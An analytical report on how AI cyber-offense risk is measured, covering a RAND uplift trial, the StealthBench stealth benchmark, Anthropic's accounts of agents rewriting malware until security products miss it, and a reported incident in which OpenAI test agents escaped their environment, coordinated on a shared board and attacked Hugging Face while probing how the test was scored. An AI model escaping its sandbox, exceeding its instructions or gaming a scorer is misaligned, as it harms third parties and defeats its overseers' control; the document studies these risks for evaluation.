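Ordinary people have none of that support. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helped them. AISI commissioned the study from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and asked everyone to attempt three chains of hacking challenges.

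Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. AI helped most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices enough basic knowledge and motivation to get started, rather than improving their work at every stage.

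Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a substantial effect. If the two skill groups were about equal in size, each comparison had roughly 40 people with AI and 40 without. An 18-point difference would then have a margin of error of about 22 points, so the true effect could be from about −4 to 40 points.

The models' safeguards also reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up messages. A criminal using a model that never refuses might gain more.

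Agents running in Claude Code on models available in April 2026 later solved all these challenges for RAND, in under an hour each. The human participants had up to eight hours for the harder ones. The agents needed only a little human help, mainly when a program stopped responding. In one case, an agent used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money. This would be an advantage against a company that had not cleaned up after an earlier break-in, but in a test it makes the second agent look more capable than it is.

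RAND did not repeat the trial with new participants, so the second study does not directly measure uplift. A novice might fail to install the agent or misunderstand what it had done. But the gap is so large that the first study's finding of little uplift probably no longer holds for people who can use agents.

A rating of uplift therefore needs to specify the kind of system people used, and it can become outdated within months. Neither study shows how a novice would fare against a real company, because the target machines did nothing to stop an attack.

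### Stealth as a missing property

An agent that works alone, reasons well and handles its tools correctly can still give itself away. *StealthBench* measures this with 14 simulated web services based on mistakes that security agents made in real testing. An agent can attack the services carefully or carelessly. For example, it might prove it can change user accounts by creating a harmless new one, or it might alter an administrator's account.

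The agent's task is to find a flaw and recover a hidden string, and its instructions do not mention stealth. Three AI models then read the log and vote on whether the agent committed a stealth failure. They look for six kinds of mistake, including leaking stolen passwords, damaging data, setting off alarms and sending requests that identify the attacker.

Across 771 runs of eight models, agents solved 68 per cent of the tasks but solved only 44 per cent without a stealth failure. The last column of this table shows the share of each model's solves that had no stealth failure.

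| Model | Solved | Solved cleanly | Share of solves that were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 54% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 53% | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 87% | 50% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65% | 41% | 63% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47% | 40% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59% | 36% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 35% | 55% |
| Trinity Large | 41% | 35% | 85% |

The researchers conclude that capability and stealth are largely independent. In the table, the two models that solved the fewest tasks were the stealthiest when they succeeded, but capability and stealth are almost unrelated among the other six. The weakest models may look stealthy because most of the tasks they solved were easy to complete cleanly. Every run of every model succeeded cleanly on one task, while on another, agents succeeded in 70 per cent of runs but never cleanly.

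These percentages don't measure the chance of being caught, because no security team or detection software was watching and some of the failures matter more to an honest tester than to a criminal. For example, deleting a customer's records ruins an authorised test but may be a saboteur's goal. Nobody asked the agents to be discreet, so the benchmark also measures their default behaviour rather than the best they could do. All three judges agreed in 88 per cent of cases, but no human experts checked their verdicts, and the judges were also among the models under test.

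The results support treating stealth as a separate property. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest the same, since the model was far better than its predecessor at long attacks but hardly any better at evading defences. However, attackers may not need much stealth. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who left a server address and several access tokens exposed, yet was behind a number of confirmed breaches.

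### Defenders who respond

Defenders can stop an attack partway through or repair the damage soon afterwards. RAND concludes that tests now need active defenders, though including them would raise the cost and make the results depend on the defenders' skill. For example, the same agent might score 80 per cent against a tired night shift and 20 per cent against a specialist team.

Recovery matters most when the attacker wants to disrupt rather than steal. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that cyber attacks have usually disappointed the armies that used them. At the start of its 2022 invasion, Russia attacked Ukraine's communications and energy systems, but only on a limited scale, and Ukraine recovered quickly. The paper cites the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's explanation that gaining speed, intensity or control tends to reduce the other two.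 An attacker in a hurry, for example, has less time to study a network and so less control over what the attack will do.

Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to weaken these limits, because most of them come from how fast people can study targets, write exploits and replace tools that defenders have discovered. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Suppose an attacker disables 10 machines an hour and the defenders restore 8. The number of disabled machines grows by 2 an hour and reaches 48 after a day. If the defenders could restore 12 an hour, the damage would never build up. The attacker's AI could have the same rating in both cases.

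Their argument rests on concepts and past cases, which do not yet include a war in which AI produced this effect. Some of the writers also work for companies that sell AI security or build attack agents. Defenders can use AI to work faster too, so faster attacks won't necessarily outpace recovery. The benefit will probably be uneven. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* warns that hospitals and schools, which criminals often attack, may lack the resources to keep up. A single threat rating for all targets hides this difference.

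### Motives, costs and the lesson of phishing

Attackers also have to decide that using AI is worth the trouble. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* lists four factors in this decision: whether AI makes an attack cheaper, lets the attacker reach more victims, can be used by people without expertise, and helps to get past defences. The damage then depends on who adopts the technology, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

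Phishing shows why good test results may not lead to more attacks. By 2023, language models could write fluent, persuasive emails at almost no cost. But the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing that year. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, which tracks attacks worldwide, saw a slow rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall. It attributed the fall to the closure of Freenom, which gave away domain names. If so, the supply of free domain names limited phishers more than the effort of writing emails did.

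The phishers may not have needed fluent writing. The paper cites the researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. A benchmark that rewards convincing emails would then measure the wrong skill.

The paper applies the same reasoning to chatbots that answer attackers' technical questions. In its tests, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed to help with at least 90 per cent of 100 realistic requests, but the best model answered correctly only 55 per cent of the time. The paper rates the risk as moderate because this help saved some time but didn't let complete beginners carry out attacks or let experts attack many more victims.

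The paper also considers the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will adopt, so broad testing is useful as an early warning even if an ability looks harmless today. It replies that researchers have limited time and need to set priorities. Both points are fair, but the objection has become stronger since early 2025 because several of the obstacles that made adoption unattractive have shrunk.

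### How far the costs have fallen

The best evidence comes from operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A state-backed team had been needed to build the scaffold for GTG-1002. Anthropic reports that every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, has since adopted the same way of working. Anyone can now download a framework that does much the same job as that scaffold. Anthropic therefore no longer treats a sophisticated attack as a reliable sign of a sophisticated attacker.

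In one of these operations, GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used AI to choose and register domain names, set up the servers behind them, send phishing emails and watch for victims who fell for them. These supporting tasks may have been what held phishers back in 2023. An assessor who looked only at how well AI wrote the emails would have missed that AI was now doing these tasks too.

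The same group used AI agents to make detection less of a setback. When a security product recognised the group's malware, the agents rewrote the program and tested it until the product no longer did. Defenders used to slow attackers down by publishing ways to recognise their tools, because replacing each tool took skilled work. If an agent can replace a tool faster than defenders can update their products, most of the work falls to the defenders. Anthropic says this is true "at least in theory". Rewriting the malware would not help an attacker whose behaviour inside the network gives them away.

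Another attacker avoided paying for AI by using a victim's stolen access key to run further attacks for about three weeks. In a separate case, suspected members of the ShinyHunters group went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data in most of these operations. Anthropic selected the cases because they were notable or new, so they show what some attackers can do, but not how often they do it. None of the cyber attackers used Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, possibly because of restricted access and safeguards. But they did serious damage with weaker models, so the highest-rated model is not necessarily the one used in the most attacks.

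### An attack that nobody ordered

These limits all concern people who want to attack someone. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, although no person had asked them to. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with reduced safeguards to find out the most they could do. The agents got out of their test environment and reached Hugging Face from there.

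Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

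METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, although OpenAI had first thought they were trying to steal the answers. Many had an impossible task. They had already worked out how to produce the string that was supposed to prove success, but they believed the scoring system would reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the string was obtained, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

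The same account shows how an unsolvable task can encourage this behaviour. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents recognised that attacking another company was probably outside their instructions but continued.

METR's three-person team spent six days at OpenAI, far too little time to read all of the roughly 1,300 logs they had. They relied heavily on AI to analyse the logs, and warn that it was often unreliable. The data was also missing a small part of the agents' activity. The exact counts are therefore less certain than the main finding that hundreds of agents took part.

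Ratings of uplift leave out this kind of attack because there was no human attacker for the AI to help. Estimates that multiply the number of attackers by the number of attacks each one attempts have the same gap, since they come to zero for this incident if assessors count only human attackers. The usual restraints did not apply either, because the agents had no fear of arrest and no need to make a profit, and OpenAI was paying for the computing.

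SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy. That is a fair description of much of what the agents did inside the network, though they also found and used zero-days. As with GTG-1002, a list of techniques would not have shown what was most unusual about the attack.

Tests of ability had given some warning, as AISI had already seen models sustain long attacks on its ranges, according to OpenAI. But those tests measured one system at a time, and the agents in this incident reached some goals together that they could not have reached alone. Defenders also limited the attack, even though the agents were among the most capable of the time. Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the attack on the company's systems before OpenAI had connected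 the activity to its own test.

A scale of delegation would also have missed the danger, because it measures what people allow an agent to do. OpenAI's later tests, which placed tempting targets around a very hard task, come closer to measuring the relevant property. To cover what happened at Hugging Face, testers would also have to give agents unsolvable tasks, let the agents find one another, and record whether they stop.
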